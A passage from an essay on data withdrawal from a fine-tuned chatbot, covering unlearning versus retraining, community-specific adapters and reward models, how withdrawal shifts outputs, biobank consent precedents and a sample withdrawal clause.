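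Other people may share a forum's preferences, so its members can't tell from the chatbot's answers whether the developer has honoured their withdrawal. If the chatbot still recommends chemical-free treatments after the forum has left, the developer may have ignored the withdrawal, or the chatbot may have learned the same preference from gardeners elsewhere. If it stops recommending them, the developer may have suppressed the recommendations without removing what the chatbot learned from the forum.

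A developer could test the unlearned model against one retrained without the withdrawn data, but it could then just use the retrained model. For a small chatbot, an auditor can more simply check which saved copy the developer started from, which records it used, and whether the withdrawn codes are missing. Unlearning makes more sense for a large model, where it can reduce the influence of withdrawn data until the next full training run.

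### Keeping the community's part separate

Removing a component is far easier than extracting data from a finished model. If the developer has kept everything it learned from the forum in an adapter and a separate reward model, it can switch off the adapter when the forum leaves. The general model is then exactly what it was before, and an auditor can confirm this by comparing two files.

When one beekeeper leaves, the developer has to retrain the adapter without her comparisons, but it doesn't have to change the general model. The developer must also avoid merging the adapter into the general model for convenience, or at least keep the unmerged version.

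Separation is harder for small communities that rely on methods such as SharedRep-RLHF, which train on several groups' data together. The more a community's reward model depends on shared training, the harder it is to remove that community's influence later or to be sure what remains. A community with several thousand comparisons can probably have both a good reward model and the ability to withdraw fully, but one with only 50 may have to choose between them.

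An adapter is also the closest thing to a sample that the developer could return. The forum could run a copy on a suitable model of its own and keep its chatbot. Arizona State University no longer had the blood samples it returned to the Havasupai, but a developer who hands over a file may still have it, so the forum also needs proof of deletion.

### What leaving does to the model

Withdrawal can leave a community worse off even when the developer completely removes the influence of its data. Suppose the community in the dilution example withdraws from a general model and the developer retrains perfectly. The pooled rate for A then rises from 76.5% to 80%, and A's lead rises from about 1.18 points to 1.39. The table shows how often the ideal tuned model would give B, the answer that members prefer, assuming that A and B were equally likely before tuning and that β is 1.

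| Arrangement | Lead in the reward model | How often the model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| The community has its own reward model | B by 2.20 | 90% |
| The community's data are in the shared pool | A by 1.18 | 23.5% |
| The community has left | A by 1.39 | 20% |

The drop from 23.5% to 20% is small because the community had so little influence on the model. With β at 0.1, the model already rarely gave B, so members wouldn't notice a difference. A community that loses its own component loses much more, because its members go from getting B 90% of the time to 20%.

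After a community withdraws, the model still affects its members. They may encounter it at work or when they contact a public service, and it still answers outsiders' questions about them, now guided only by other people's preferences.

When a community leaves a shared model, the model fits its members less well, but taking back blood samples doesn't make existing findings worse. Once the Havasupai had their samples back, nobody could use them to produce another finding about the tribe, and the earlier findings were unaffected. Being absent from genomic research can still harm a community. Soares and colleagues report that Indigenous peoples contribute only 0.02% of the samples in genetic studies worldwide, and that this lack of diversity could widen inequalities in health care. But that harm comes from missing out on future benefits rather than from making an existing product worse.

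Leaving is therefore a weak form of protest. The developer loses 5% of its data, and its model then matches the remaining 95% of annotators slightly better than before. If the developer measures only average satisfaction among those who remain, it may even count the departure as an improvement.

A community should see these figures before it decides whether to withdraw. UK Biobank offers participants smaller steps than full withdrawal, and a community may likewise prefer to supply no new comparisons but leave the old ones in place. It could also withdraw but ask the developer to keep testing the model on questions that members wrote, which takes no training data from them. Even if the community wants no further contact, the developer should stop claiming that the model reflects the community's preferences.

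### A clause that a developer could honour

The forum's agreement already ends permission after 12 months unless the forum renews it. The participants in Ibadan disagreed about how long consent lasts, suggesting five years, 20 years, and even 50 to 100. Ikhane and colleagues conclude that both the time elapsed and how far a new use departs from what donors expected should count. Chatbots change quickly, so a much shorter period makes sense for them.

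The clause below assumes that the developer has confined the forum's data to an adapter and a separate reward model, as the agreement's limit on permitted uses would allow. The clause is inferred from biobanks' terms and research on unlearning, and its deadlines are examples.

1. **A member leaves.** Any member may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and keeps their pay. The developer deletes their comparisons within 30 days and uses them in no new training. Within six months it retrains the reward model and the adapter without them, and deletes the old versions.
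2. **The forum leaves.** The forum may withdraw by a vote of its members, whether or not the developer has broken a promise. It may stop new collection only, stop new uses as well, or end the project. Permission also ends if the forum doesn't renew it.
3. **Before the vote.** The developer shows members how the general model answers their test questions without the adapter.
4. **If the project ends.** The developer switches off the adapter within seven days and stops using the forum's name. Within 30 days it gives the forum a copy of the adapter, then deletes its own copies, the reward model and the comparisons.
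5. **Members who want to stay.** The developer may invite them to join another project as individuals. It needs their new consent and may not present their answers as the forum's.
6. **Copies.** The developer keeps a list of everyone who has received the comparisons, the adapter or the reward model. It tells them to delete their copies and reports to the forum who has not confirmed.
7. **Proof.** The auditor checks the training records and the remaining files. The developer may not rely on machine unlearning alone to meet a deadline.
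8. **Limits.** The developer cannot recall answers that the chatbot has already given, totals that it has published with the committee's approval, or copies that someone refuses to delete.

Annotators could get a shorter version: "You can leave whenever you like. We will delete your answers within 30 days and rebuild the chatbot without them within six months. Until then, it may still reflect what you told us."
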